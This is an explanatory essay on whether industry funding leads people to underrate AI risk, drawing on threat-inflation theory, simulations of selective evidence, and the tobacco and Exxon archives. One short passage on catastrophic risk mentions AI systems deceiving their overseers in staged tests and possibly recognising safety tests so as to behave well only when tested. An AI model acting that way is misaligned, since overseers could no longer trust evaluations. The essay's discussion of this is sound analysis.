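# Industry Money and the Downplaying of AI Risk

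## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Critics of the AI industry claim that companies, their investors and the think tanks they fund lead the public and lawmakers to rate the dangers of artificial intelligence lower than the evidence warrants. They often compare this to tobacco and oil companies funding efforts to cast doubt on the harm their products did. Another common claim is that AI companies and safety advocates (people and groups who press for stronger safeguards on advanced AI) exaggerate the danger because alarm brings them attention, money or favorable laws.

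Both claims concern how a society argues over a danger that most of its members cannot check for themselves. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in the context of war, where governments often have a motive to make a threat look large. Much of their theory applies to AI, but one important part applies poorly.

### The marketplace of ideas

The marketplace of ideas is the view that open debate weeds out false claims because rivals and experts have reason to expose them. It goes back at least to John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644) and John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), and it has long served as an argument for free speech. Scholars of international security later used it to explain why established democracies should avoid foolish wars. Voters die in wars and pay for them in taxes, so they have reason to look hard at the case for one. The press, independent experts and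 opposition parties examine that case for them, and a leader who expects exposure will not try a weak argument.

The theory does not require anyone to be honest. *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter on American defence politics from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of an army that exaggerates an enemy's strength to win money for more soldiers. The air force then has reason to correct the record, since the money may come out of its own budget. In the case of AI, the correction might come from a rival company, an insurer or an ambitious journalist.

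Snyder and Ballentine (1996), in *Nationalism and the Marketplace of Ideas*, applied the model to nationalism, and Jack Snyder returned to it in his book *From Voting to Violence* (2000). Wikisum's *Snyder*, an unsigned set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists three conditions under which the market works badly: a few people control the supply of information, different parts of the audience hear different things, and the institutions that check facts are weak. The notes add that a partial monopoly can mislead people more than a total one, because readers discount a state newspaper but trust a press that looks free. If that is right, a think tank that appears independent may help an industry more than the industry's own press office can.

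### Why the market fails, and in which direction

Threat inflation means persuading the public or officials that a danger is greater than the evidence warrants. The standard example is the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked why a mature democracy with a free press did not correct that case. Most of the weaknesses he found could also make people underrate a danger.

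Only the White House could see all the American intelligence on Iraq, and before Congress voted on the war, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate but kept back forty caveats and dissents. An AI company has a similar advantage because it knows what its unreleased models did in testing and what has gone wrong in use, while outsiders mostly learn what it chooses to publish. The motives differ, though, since a government that wants a war gains when the hidden evidence seems alarming, and a company that wants customers and few rules usually gains when it seems reassuring.

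Ordinary voters rarely close such a gap. According to the Cato Institute chapter, working out how a policy affects one's interests takes more effort than one person can expect it to be worth, so most people stay ignorant and rely on party or ideology. Those with a lot at stake do gather the information, hire experts and try to persuade everybody else.

Unequal authority matters too, since people who cannot check a claim tend to go by who makes it. The White House could choose the subject of debate and make its critics answer point by point. It could also disparage the weapons inspectors. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said by 52 to 36 percent that they would trust the administration over the inspectors. The people who build AI systems may have a similar advantage when a senator asks them whether those systems are dangerous.

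The analogy is weakest here because Kaufmann ties the authority advantage to national security. In domestic policy, he argues, Congress, the courts, parties, unions and churches all have some standing, and normally no side has a great advantage in deciding what the argument is about. Most AI regulation is domestic policy, so anyone who applies his account to the AI industry has to show where the industry's extra authority comes from. Technical knowledge is the obvious candidate, but several of the best-known people who warn of an AI catastrophe are themselves leading AI researchers.

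Weak counter-expertise carries over more easily. Kaufmann cites a count of the 393 people quoted on Iraq during two weeks of American network news in early 2003. More than half were US officials, and 17 percent voiced any scepticism about the policy. He also describes how committed think tanks could answer any critic with an expert of seemingly equal standing, which left a public unable to judge credentials with no basis for choosing between them. This kind of stalemate did not stop the war, but it is enough for somebody who wants a government to do nothing. The Cato chapter notes that power in the United States is so spread out that the system tends to leave things as they are, and warnings of danger rarely succeed. In this respect, it should be easier to downplay a new danger than to exaggerate it.

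Kaufmann's first explanation is a change of subject. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters want binding safety rules for AI and 40 do not. The 40 raise a second question, whether the country will lose a technological race to a rival, and 20 of the 60 come to care about that more than about safety. A candidate who would scrap the rules now has 60 votes, although 60 voters would still prefer to keep them. Nobody in this example has a false belief about AI, and Kaufmann notes that the manoeuvre can work even on people who see what is going on. The law can therefore move away from the evidence while public beliefs stay the same, so the two need to be studied separately.

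The Cato chapter also contains something close to a theory of the reverse case. Its argument turns on who would pay for the response to a threat and who would gain:

- Where the gains go to a few and everyone shares the cost, as with much military spending, governments tend to respond expensively and aggressively.
- Where a few pay and everyone shares the gain, the threat "may provoke little response".
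- Where a few pay and another few gain, there will be controversy and a fairly balanced response.
- Where nobody has much at stake, the response will be indifferent.

Binding rules on advanced AI seem to belong in the second group, since a handful of developers would bear most of the cost and the benefit would be spread thinly across everyone. In that group, one would expect a reverse failure, in which well-funded voices lead the public or officials to rate a danger lower than the evidence warrants. But safety advocates also have donors and paid staff, and some companies might profit from rules. If those interests are strong enough, AI belongs in the third group, and the debate should be noisy and roughly fair. Theory cannot settle which group AI belongs in, but funding and lobbying records can help.

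Scholars also disagree about how badly the market fails, and why. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), an article in the journal *Security Studies*, accepts that it failed over Iraq but rejects the usual explanations, presidential power and public fear after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005) summarises a reply to Kaufmann in which Ronald Krebs argued that the opposition could not have won once the administration had decided on war. If Krebs is right, better information would not have let the opposition win, and a bad outcome is poor evidence that selective use of facts caused it.

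In *The Marketplace of Ideas* (1984), the legal scholar Stanley Ingber argues that the marketplace of ideas is always "severely skewed" towards an entrenched power structure and its ideology, and that attempts at reform are no better. Thrall and Armstrong, in *Bear Market*, a chapter prompted by Russian interference in the 2016 US election, think that people overstate the market's failure. They concede some ground on immunisation, where growing numbers of Americans have taken up a view that should lose under the model. That case is a warning for the AI debate, because parents who refuse vaccines underrate a disease even though the vaccine makers, who have plenty of money, are on the other side.

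### Present harms and catastrophic risk

"The risks of AI" covers both present harms and catastrophic risk. Present harms are damage that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud or loss of privacy. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or loss of human control.

A company may play down one kind of AI risk and stress another. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants could warn about superintelligence and not mention the applicants its product wrongly rejects. Another could admit to biased outputs, promise to fix them, and dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction. Warnings of catastrophe can even work as advertising, because they imply that the product is immensely powerful. Cigarette makers never had much to gain from stressing how dangerous their future products might be, which is one reason to be careful with the tobacco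 comparison. If an AI company stresses remote dangers to draw attention away from present ones, a critic of industry will call that downplaying and a sceptic of AI doom will call it hype, and each will be right about part of what the company is doing.

The evidence also differs. Researchers can count fraud losses or test a hiring tool for bias, but they cannot count catastrophes that have not happened.

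### Two uses of "regulatory capture"

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement in 1971: "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). As already described, this happens because a few firms with a great deal at stake organise themselves, while millions of citizens with a little at stake do not.

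In arguments about AI, people use the term for two opposite complaints. Some mean that the industry uses its influence to block or weaken rules. Others mean that the largest firms want rules, because they can easily afford compliance costs that can bankrupt a start-up. David Sacks made the second complaint against the AI company Anthropic in 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI.

Each complaint implies a different pattern of lobbying. If the industry is blocking rules, the largest firms should be spending money to oppose them. If large firms want to burden their rivals, they should be backing strict rules while start-ups and their investors resist. A firm can also do some of each, fighting a demanding state bill while supporting a mild national one. Stigler's sentence covers that case, because an industry can acquire a rule whose main effect is to remove other rules. Federal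 preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, could work this way. A company's statement that it "supports regulation" is therefore of little use as evidence without reading the bill it supports.

Dickinson, a law professor, thinks new AI statutes will favour incumbents whatever their sponsors intend. He argues that regulators lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for a fast-moving technology, and that the best-organised companies end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. He also sees an old pattern, from the printing press to comic books and video games, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He would rely instead on general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud.

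That is a serious argument about present harms, where a victim can go to court. It is less convincing on catastrophic risk, since a lawsuit after a disaster that kills thousands comes too late for most of the victims. Dickinson would presumably answer that legislators cannot foresee such a disaster well enough to write a good rule against it. That dispute is about how much anyone can know in advance, and the theory of capture does not help resolve it.

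### Four tests

To show a reverse failure, rather than merely a debate that critics of industry are losing, one needs evidence on four points:

1. One side has far more money or access to officials than the other.
2. Its message understates what it knows, or what the evidence shows.
3. Rebuttals fail to reach the audience.
4. Beliefs or laws end up further from the evidence as a result.

The same tests can check the opposite claim, that safety advocates or companies inflate the threat, if "overstates" replaces "understates" in the second test. A debate may also fail both versions of the tests, in which case neither side dominates it.

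Industry spending alone is weak evidence that AI risk is being downplayed, because the side that spends more may be right. The rest of the claim depends on this spending, but the figures are useful only if a researcher first works out who is on which side. Adding up the spending of the whole AI industry would be a mistake if some firms were lobbying for a bill and others against it.

The second test can use Kaufmann's four marks of threat inflation, any one of which is enough, by reversing them to detect downplaying. The first is a claim beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible; for downplaying, it is a claim that falls below that range. The second is a run of worst-case assertions on largely unrelated questions. A company that took the most comforting view on jobs, bioweapons and loss of control would be just as suspect, because honest analysis of separate questions seldom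 comes out the same way each time. The third is a double standard, such as asking for controlled studies of harm while accepting anecdotes as proof of benefit. The fourth is circular reasoning, such as arguing that a product must be safe because the company released it, and that the company would not have released it unless it were safe. None of this requires a lie. The Cato chapter observes that one can inflate a threat by describing a dangerous possibility and leaving out how improbable it is. One can also downplay a threat without saying anything false, by describing the likely case and leaving out the rare and terrible one.

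Counting who gets quoted, as the Iraq news study did, is a first step in the third test. But national totals can hide differences between audiences. Snyder's example, in the Wikisum notes, is Alfred Hugenberg, a nationalist press owner who held about half of Germany's news outlets in the years before Hitler. His outlets served the classes most open to nationalism, and the liberal big-city newspapers hardly reached those readers. For AI, the audience that matters most may be small, perhaps the legislators and staff who deal with a particular bill.

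The fourth test is the hardest to apply to catastrophic risk from AI. Kaufmann could apply it to Iraq because American inspectors searched the country after the invasion and found no weapons to match the claims. He could compare that result with polls in which 57 percent of Americans still believed a year later that Iraq had possessed such weapons. No comparable search can be done for AI. Serious researchers put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from close to zero to better than even, so almost any public statement about it falls within the range that some expert would defend. Averaging the experts' estimates does not solve the problem, because the average depends on whom one counts as an expert, and some of them work for the companies.

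Experiments can show that a message changes people's beliefs, but not whether the new beliefs are more accurate. Suppose the public puts some risk at 20 percent and an industry campaign lowers that estimate to 10 percent. The new estimate is more accurate if the true figure is 5 percent and less accurate if it is 30 percent, but the experiment would give the same result in both cases.

Narrower questions can be answered. Researchers can check whether people know what a company's published tests found, how often a kind of fraud occurs, or what a bill would require, and then see whether exposure to one side's message makes people's answers more or less accurate. This may be enough for present harms, but for catastrophic risk it measures only how well people know the record so far. Laws are even harder to evaluate this way, because a legislator who has judged the risk correctly may still vote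 against a safety bill because it is badly drafted.

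## Formal models of how selective evidence misleads

Philosophers of science have built mathematical models to study how much a company can mislead people, even those who reason well, by choosing which true findings they hear about. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models what the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call the tobacco strategy, in which an industry promotes real studies that happen to favour it and also funds new studies but publishes only the favourable ones. Cigarette makers did both from the 1950s, but it is hard to tell from history alone how much the strategy delayed regulation, because smoking was already part of the culture and the companies also gave money to politicians. Researchers can run a simulation with and without the propagandist, keep everything else the same, and compare the results.

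### The model

A group of scientists must choose between two actions, such as two treatments for a disease. Everybody knows that action A works half the time. Action B is new and works either slightly more or slightly less often than A. In the simulations B is always better, but the scientists do not know that.

Each scientist starts with a random credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that B is better. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times. The others stick with A and learn nothing new from it. The scientists then share their results with the colleagues they are linked to, and everyone uses Bayes' rule to update their credence on the new evidence. A run ends when every scientist is more than 99 percent sure of B, or when none of them is still trying it.

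Weatherall and colleagues added policy makers and a propagandist to this older model of scientific communities. Policy makers listen to some of the scientists and update their credences in the same way, but run no experiments. They begin as sceptics, with credences between 0 and 0.5. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and can reach every policy maker. Under selective sharing, the first half of the tobacco strategy, the propagandist passes on only those results from each round that make B look worse than A. The model can represent a dangerous product if the true hypothesis is that the product does harm and the false one is that it is safe.

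The simulations covered groups of 4 to 50 scientists, studies of 1 to 1,000 trials, and success rates for B from 0.51 to 0.7. Some policy makers listened to one scientist, and others to all of them. The published results are averages over 1,000 runs, excluding the runs (at most a tenth) in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer.

### A worked example

Suppose that B's true success rate is 0.55 and the rival hypothesis is that it is 0.45. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 0.55/0.45, about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. A study's effect on the odds therefore depends only on its net score, which is its successes minus its failures. A ten-trial study with four successes and six failures has a net score of −2, so it multiplies the odds by (0.55/0.45)^-2, or about 0.67.

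Although B works more often than not, a ten-trial study will show four successes or fewer about 26 percent of the time. If a propagandist passes on ten studies with four successes each, a policy maker who started at even odds will end at odds of about 0.018, or less than a 2 percent chance, that B works more often than not. Finding ten studies with four successes or fewer takes about 38 studies. Those 38, reported in full, would favour the truth by roughly 2,000 to 1, because successes outnumber failures by one in the average ten-trial study.

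The policy maker in this example calculates correctly, and all ten studies are genuine, but she wrongly treats them as the only ones. If she knew that 38 studies existed, and that the other 28 had not come out below half, she could work out odds of more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth without reading any of the 28. So knowing how many tests somebody ran matters a great deal for outsiders, even if they never see most of the results.

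A hundred ten-trial studies would break down roughly like this:

| Successes out of ten | Number of studies | Combined net score |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more | 50 | +179 |
| Five | 23 | 0 |
| Four or fewer | 26 | −79 |

The propagandist supplies the −79. Policy makers who also listened to all the scientists directly would receive the full +100 and slowly learn the truth. Those who listened to only half of them would receive +50 and drift towards the false belief. To break even, policy makers would have to listen to about 79 percent of the scientists, far more than most legislators could manage.

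Larger studies change this. A hundred-trial study falls below half only about 13 percent of the time, and the average one has a net score of +10. Among a hundred such studies, the misleading ones have a combined net score of about −82, compared with +1,000 for all hundred. Listening to about 8 percent of the scientists is enough to offset the misleading studies.

### Who wins the tug of war

Weatherall and colleagues describe the same contest in general terms. On average, each round multiplies a policy maker's credence by two factors, one for the scientists that is always above 1 and one for the propagandist that is always below 1. When the product is below 1, policy makers can approach certainty in the false belief while the scientists become nearly certain of the true one.

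Policy makers do better when they consult more scientists, when B is much better than A, and when each study is large. But if they consult a fixed number of scientists, adding more scientists to the field often makes things worse, because it gives the propagandist more outliers to choose from. Earlier work by Kevin Zollman had shown that scientists may benefit from sharing results slowly, since they are less likely to settle too early on a mistake. But when studies are small and the difference between the actions is slight, the longer debate also gives the propagandist more time to mislead policy makers.

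A field also produces more misleading studies when it divides its trials among many small ones. It could use 1,000 trials to run 100 studies of 10 trials each, about 26 of which will mislead, or 10 studies of 100 trials each, one or two of which will. Weatherall and colleagues therefore want funders to back a few large studies, and universities to stop rewarding researchers for producing many small ones.

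The second half of the tobacco strategy is biased production, in which the industry pays for its own studies and publishes only those that favour it. In this version of the model, the propagandist experiments exactly as the scientists do and fakes no data. More money makes the propagandist more effective, and so does splitting the trials into smaller studies. With enough money for a thousand trials, the extreme choice is to run a thousand studies of one trial each and publish the 450 or so failures. A single study of a thousand trials would show a success rate below half less than once in a thousand attempts, so the propagandist would almost always have nothing to publish.

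Selectively sharing independent research is often more powerful than biased production. In a large field working on a hard question, honest scientists will produce plenty of misleading results without industry funding, and nobody can dismiss those as industry research. According to Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion*, dozens of good studies found no link between tobacco and cancer, while hundreds found one.

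These results depend on rather naive policy makers, who never ask why one of their sources always reports the same kind of result and can count a study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulations without the double counting and got similar results, though the propagandist was weaker. They did not simulate policy makers who adjust for selective reporting, but economists have studied such audiences. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Cotton, 2017) discusses a model by Arianna Degan, Ming Li and Huan Xie in which a researcher who dislikes a first result may draw a second and report that instead. An evaluator who knows this should discount good news accordingly, and may even end up better off than if the researcher could not select results.

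Legislators know that lobbyists are partial, which is a real limit on the model. This knowledge protects them less when the evidence reaches them through a source that looks independent, or when they do not know how many studies they are not seeing. Weatherall and colleagues note that suspicion can also do harm, because some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources produce lasting polarisation.

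### Journalists who report both sides

Journalists also select evidence, usually without wanting to mislead anyone. In another version of the model, a journalist replaces the propagandist as the policy makers' only source. Each round, the journalist shares one result that favours B and one that favours A, repeating the last one if a side has no new result. Weatherall and colleagues compared this balanced reporting with sharing two results at random and with sharing every result. Balanced reporting never gave policy makers more accurate beliefs than either alternative, and it often gave them much less accurate ones. But whenever the scientists reached the truth, the policy makers still moved towards it, only more slowly.

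In the worked example, a study that favours the truth has an average net score of about +3.6, and a misleading one about −3.0. A balanced pair therefore adds about half a point, whereas two studies picked at random add two points. The balanced journalist's readers still learn, but about a quarter as fast.

Balanced reporting fares better in a later model. Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, simulated readers who try to learn from the news how severe some kind of event usually is, such as a hurricane season. The journalists might exaggerate, report only extreme events, or balance their coverage by pairing every event above a socially accepted "neutral" value with one below it. Pairing pulled readers towards the neutral value, which misled them when the truth was different. But when journalists also exaggerated or picked extremes, pairing often helped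 by cancelling part of the distortion. It still left readers thinking that events vary more than they do. If readers had confirmation bias (a tendency to ignore reports that clash with their beliefs), balanced reporting could also split them into opposed groups.

How balanced reporting affects beliefs about AI therefore depends on which position journalists treat as the middle and how much hype they are balancing. If the accepted middle is that AI is an ordinary technology, pairing opposing views will pull readers towards that position whether or not it is correct.

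### Funding scientists who already agree

An industry with money for research can also find honest scientists whose methods already favour its product and give them more resources. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*.

Their example is a class of heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so it seemed plausible that drugs that suppressed them would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by counting deaths, which takes years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, checked only whether the heartbeat became more regular, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded this second kind of study and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should assess the drugs. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly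 side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial reported in 1989 showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies paid him, and industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

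Holman and Bruner simulate a community of 20 scientists who compare a drug with no treatment. On average, the drug succeeds 45 percent of the time and no treatment 50 percent, but each scientist's method has its own success rates, scattered around these averages. Some honest methods therefore make the drug look better than no treatment. In one set of runs, a drug company funds every scientist whose method puts the drug's success rate more than three percentage points above its true value. Funding adds 20 or 100 trials a round to a scientist's usual 50 to 100. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of one who remains, with productive scientists more likely to be copied. Methods that overstate the drug's success rate spread in this way even though no scientist ever changes method.

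Even modest company funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option. The funding had no effect when all the scientists had the same success rates, since the company then had nobody to prefer. A public funder that rewarded the most productive scientists made matters worse, because the company's money had made its favourites productive. The community did much better if the public funder ignored company-funded work when judging applicants.

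Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) raised the objection that no company knows in advance how biased each scientist's method is. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, they built a version of the model in which the company started without this knowledge and learned from the results of the scientists it had funded. The company could still pull a community of 100 scientists away from the truth, most easily when their methods varied widely. Adding a second funder who chose scientists at random weakened the effect. But both funders could pay as many scientists as they liked, which no real budget allows, so the simulation gives little indication of how strong the effect would be in practice.

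Some evidence from medicine fits these models. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews in which company-sponsored studies favoured the sponsor more often than independent studies did, although the sponsored studies' methods were at least as good by the usual checks. Industrial selection would produce that pattern, but so would leaving failed studies unpublished or comparing the sponsor's drug with a weak one. The models also leave out the useful discoveries that company money may pay for. *What, Me Worry?*, a review of two literatures, reports that nearly all philosophers of science find partnerships between companies and universities corrosive, while scholars of research policy find them generally beneficial. It concludes that each group sees only part of the effect.

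### Which questions about AI fit

The models apply to questions that researchers can test repeatedly, sometimes getting the wrong answer by chance. Many present harms raise such questions. Researchers can test a hiring tool for bias, for instance, on many samples of job applications. The models also apply to evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or will agree to do. A developer could run many small evaluations and publish only the reassuring ones. Large effects are harder to hide this way. If a system complies with nine harmful requests out of ten, hardly any honest test will make it look safe. Subtle effects are the greater worry, such as how months of talking to a chatbot affect a lonely person.

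The real situation is worse than the simulations in one respect. Selective sharing assumes many independent scientists whose work anyone can read, but outsiders depend largely on what AI companies choose to publish. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that non-disclosure agreements also generally bind researchers inside technology companies. While an AI system is still inside the company, there may be no outside scientists to produce evidence that counters the company's.

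Bak-Coleman and colleagues take their examples mostly from social media. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the platform banned several important accounts. Hate speech was also falling on other platforms at the time, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. They think the company had probably tried other measures, but this is a guess, because outsiders can't see how many it tried. They also compare the statistical standards in two studies involving Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta used a lenient threshold (p below 0.1) in a study of benefits to well-being. In a collaboration on possible harms to the 2020 US election, votes for Trump fell 2.6 percent among people who left the platform. The uncorrected p-value was 0.015, but the drop was not significant after a stricter correction. Such a correction is good practice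 when researchers test many outcomes at once, so the complaint is about the leniency of the first study.

AI products also change quickly. In the simulations, B's success rate stays fixed, so evidence about it keeps accumulating. A company that replaces its model every few months can say, sometimes correctly, that last year's studies are out of date, and researchers then have to gather some of the evidence again.

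These models fit catastrophic risk much less well, because nobody can run repeated trials of an AI takeover and hide the ones that went badly. Researchers can repeatedly test for warning signs, such as whether a system deceives its overseers in a staged setting, and a company could report those tests selectively. But the models also require agreement on what each result means. In the worked example, everyone accepts that a failure divides the odds by 1.22. If a system behaves well in a thousand safety tests, one expert will be reassured while another will suspect that it recognised the tests, and publishing every result would not settle their disagreement.

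Of the formal models, industrial selection applies best to AI risk because it describes how funding favors certain researchers and methods. Some researchers think only measured harms should count as evidence, while others reason from how a more capable system would probably behave. A company could fund the first group without corrupting anyone, and a donor who fears catastrophe could just as easily fund the second.

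### When both sides select

The propagandist in these models could be an advocacy group instead of a company. If the product is in fact safe, a group that circulates only alarming studies could mislead policy makers in the same way. The models therefore cannot show that industry is the side misleading them.

The worked example can also show roughly what happens when two selective sides compete. If each side passes on every study that suits it, policy makers receive both the +179 and the −79, and miss only the uninformative ties. Two partisans with enough resources can therefore inform policy makers as well as one honest reporter, as believers in the marketplace of ideas would hope. If each side gets the same number of studies through, policy makers learn slowly, as they do from balanced journalism. The side that is right begins to lose ground when its opponent gets about 17 percent more studies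 through. With hundred-trial studies, the opponent would need to get more than twice as many through. Unequal money is therefore most dangerous where studies are small and noisy.

This assumes that policy makers listen to both sides. In the model of *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), people hold beliefs on several subjects and put more trust in evidence from those who share their other beliefs. If legislators see AI safety as the opposing party's cause, they may discount one side's evidence however much of it there is, and competition between the sides will correct very little.

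The two sides may also select evidence on different subjects. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) analyse companies that promote accurate research on other causes of a harm they contribute to. Coca-Cola, for instance, funded research on exercise and obesity. The paper's basic example is a person who is sneezing and may have a cold, hay fever or both. Learning that the pollen count is high makes a cold less likely, because the pollen already explains the sneezing. In the same way, good evidence that inactivity causes obesity can rationally lower one's estimate of how much soft drinks contribute.

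In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry paid for research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups paid for research on sugar and heart disease. O'Connor and Freeborn cite historians who found that the sugar money went to mainstream researchers doing good work. Each industry was trying to distract people from its own product, but such competition can leave the public better informed if people hear about both possible dangers. In the AI debate, one side might pay for work on discrimination and the other for work on loss of control. These are separate harms, not rival explanations of the same one, so evidence about one need not lower anyone's estimate of the other, but they still compete for legislators' time.

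## What the tobacco and oil archives show

Only records can show whether a company tried to mislead people, because a simulation is limited to how a propagandist would do it. Tobacco and oil are the usual examples because outsiders eventually read the companies' files and could compare them with the companies' public statements from the time.

### How the tobacco files came out

The first files came from a whistleblower. According to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, Merrell Williams took documents from a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and two lawyers passed them to Congress. In 1994 somebody using the name "Mr. Butts" also sent a few thousand pages to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who gave them to the university's library. According to UCSF Library, Brown & Williamson sued to remove them, but the court cited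 the public's right to know and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) then introduced a series of medical journal articles based on the documents.

Lawsuits made far more tobacco industry documents public. Mississippi, Minnesota, Florida and Texas each sued the industry to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and the other states followed. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the companies to place millions of documents in public depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England. Later that year, a settlement with 46 states made the American companies publish their documents online. UCSF opened its archive in 2002 with 40 million pages, and a federal court later ordered the companies to keep releasing litigation documents until 2021.

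UCSF's collection now covers other industries too and holds about 150 million pages, too many for anyone to read. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a search tool that joins it with collections at Columbia, the City University of New York and Stanford. The tool runs on a language model made by Anthropic, which works only from documents the researcher has selected and must label any claim that comes from its training instead. A separate program checks its quotations against the source text. In the developers' own preliminary tests, these safeguards reduced invented claims. The developers also warn that companies gave up these files under duress and that some memos may have been written with a future lawsuit in mind, so even a memo that looks frank needs checking against other records.

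### What the tobacco files prove

By late 1953, studies linking smoking to lung cancer had reached the popular press. The heads of nearly every major American cigarette maker, though not Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December to plan a response. According to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, they turned to public relations advisers the next day, which may be why some accounts date the meeting to the 15th.

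PBS's *A Council of War* quotes two memos by Hill & Knowlton, the public relations firm that tobacco executives hired. According to the first, the executives wanted a campaign "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". In the second, written nine days later, the firm called the link between cigarettes and cancer "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nobody could stop people from being interested in their health. In January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. They told readers that there was no proof that cigarettes cause lung cancer, said they believed their products were harmless, and promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

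Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes a 1963 admission by the industry's lawyers, Covington & Burling, that most of that research was broad, basic work "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". Such research can be sound, which makes it hard for outsiders to object to. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the campaign depended on tying academics to the industry in this way. The method was not entirely new. In 1954 the committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* treats his hiring as a way for tobacco companies to learn from the sugar industry, although the hiring alone does not show what he taught them.

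The best-known document is a 1969 marketing plan that contains the line "Doubt is our product". Some accounts attribute it to R. J. Reynolds, but UCSF's archive files it under Brown & Williamson. The confusion may come from a later takeover, since Reynolds now owns Brown & Williamson, according to Hazards' *Spin cycle*. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces the catalogue entry and adds an educated guess that Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, wrote most of the plan.

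This plan shows an intent to create a public controversy as a way of selling cigarettes. It is weaker evidence that the industry knew cigarettes were deadly, although people often cite it as proof of that. The plan goes on to say that a controversy would be a chance to put across "the real facts", and an adjoining list of objectives calls the link to lung cancer a "false conviction". The writers may have been sincere, or they may have been writing what their superiors wanted to read.

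A July 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, is better evidence of what the company knew. In it he assessed the damage that a forthcoming US Surgeon General's report might do and stated plainly that nicotine is addictive, which the company did not tell its customers.

The federal government brought many such documents together in a racketeering case. Gladys Kessler (2006), the trial judge, ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had falsely denied and minimised the harm of smoking for decades. CNNMoney (2006) reported that she traced the conspiracy to the Plaza Hotel meeting. The companies had argued that their 1954 promises were not false when made and that they had kept them. Kessler rejected most of their defence and found fraud in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged. An appeal court upheld the companies' liability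 in 2009 and sent back four points in her order, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*.

Kessler found that scientists had no consensus on the link between smoking and cancer from 1953 until the Surgeon General's report established one in 1964. She still held that the companies' false denials began in the 1950s, because they had already recognised the link in internal documents. A company can therefore deceive the public about a danger that scientists are still debating, if it publicly denies evidence its own people have accepted.

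### Exxon's projections and its public statements

The oil files came out through journalists in 2015, when reporters at InsideClimate News, and others working with the *Los Angeles Times*, published stories based on old company papers and interviews with former employees. Exxon's scientists had studied global warming seriously since the late 1970s. The company accused the reporters of quoting selectively and invited people to read the documents for themselves.

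*Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), by Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, compares the positions taken in 187 ExxonMobil documents, including internal papers, peer-reviewed articles and paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times*. About 80 percent of the internal documents and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers accepted that climate change is real and caused by humans. Only 12 percent of the paid opinion pieces did, while 81 percent expressed doubt.

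ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this kind of document coding, who called the study unreliable and biased. A company vice-president, Vijay Swarup, later objected in the same journal that the study had mixed up two companies. Exxon and Mobil were rivals until they merged in 1999, and Mobil had placed the earlier newspaper advertisements, so Exxon's private knowledge could not show that they were dishonest. This was a fair criticism of the original comparison. Supran and Oreskes replied with further documents and argued that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

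Another defence is that Exxon hid nothing, since its scientists published in journals anyone could read. Supran and Oreskes accept that those scientists advanced climate science. But few newspaper readers see climate journals, so a company can publish accurate research there and still leave most people misinformed by what it says in newspapers.

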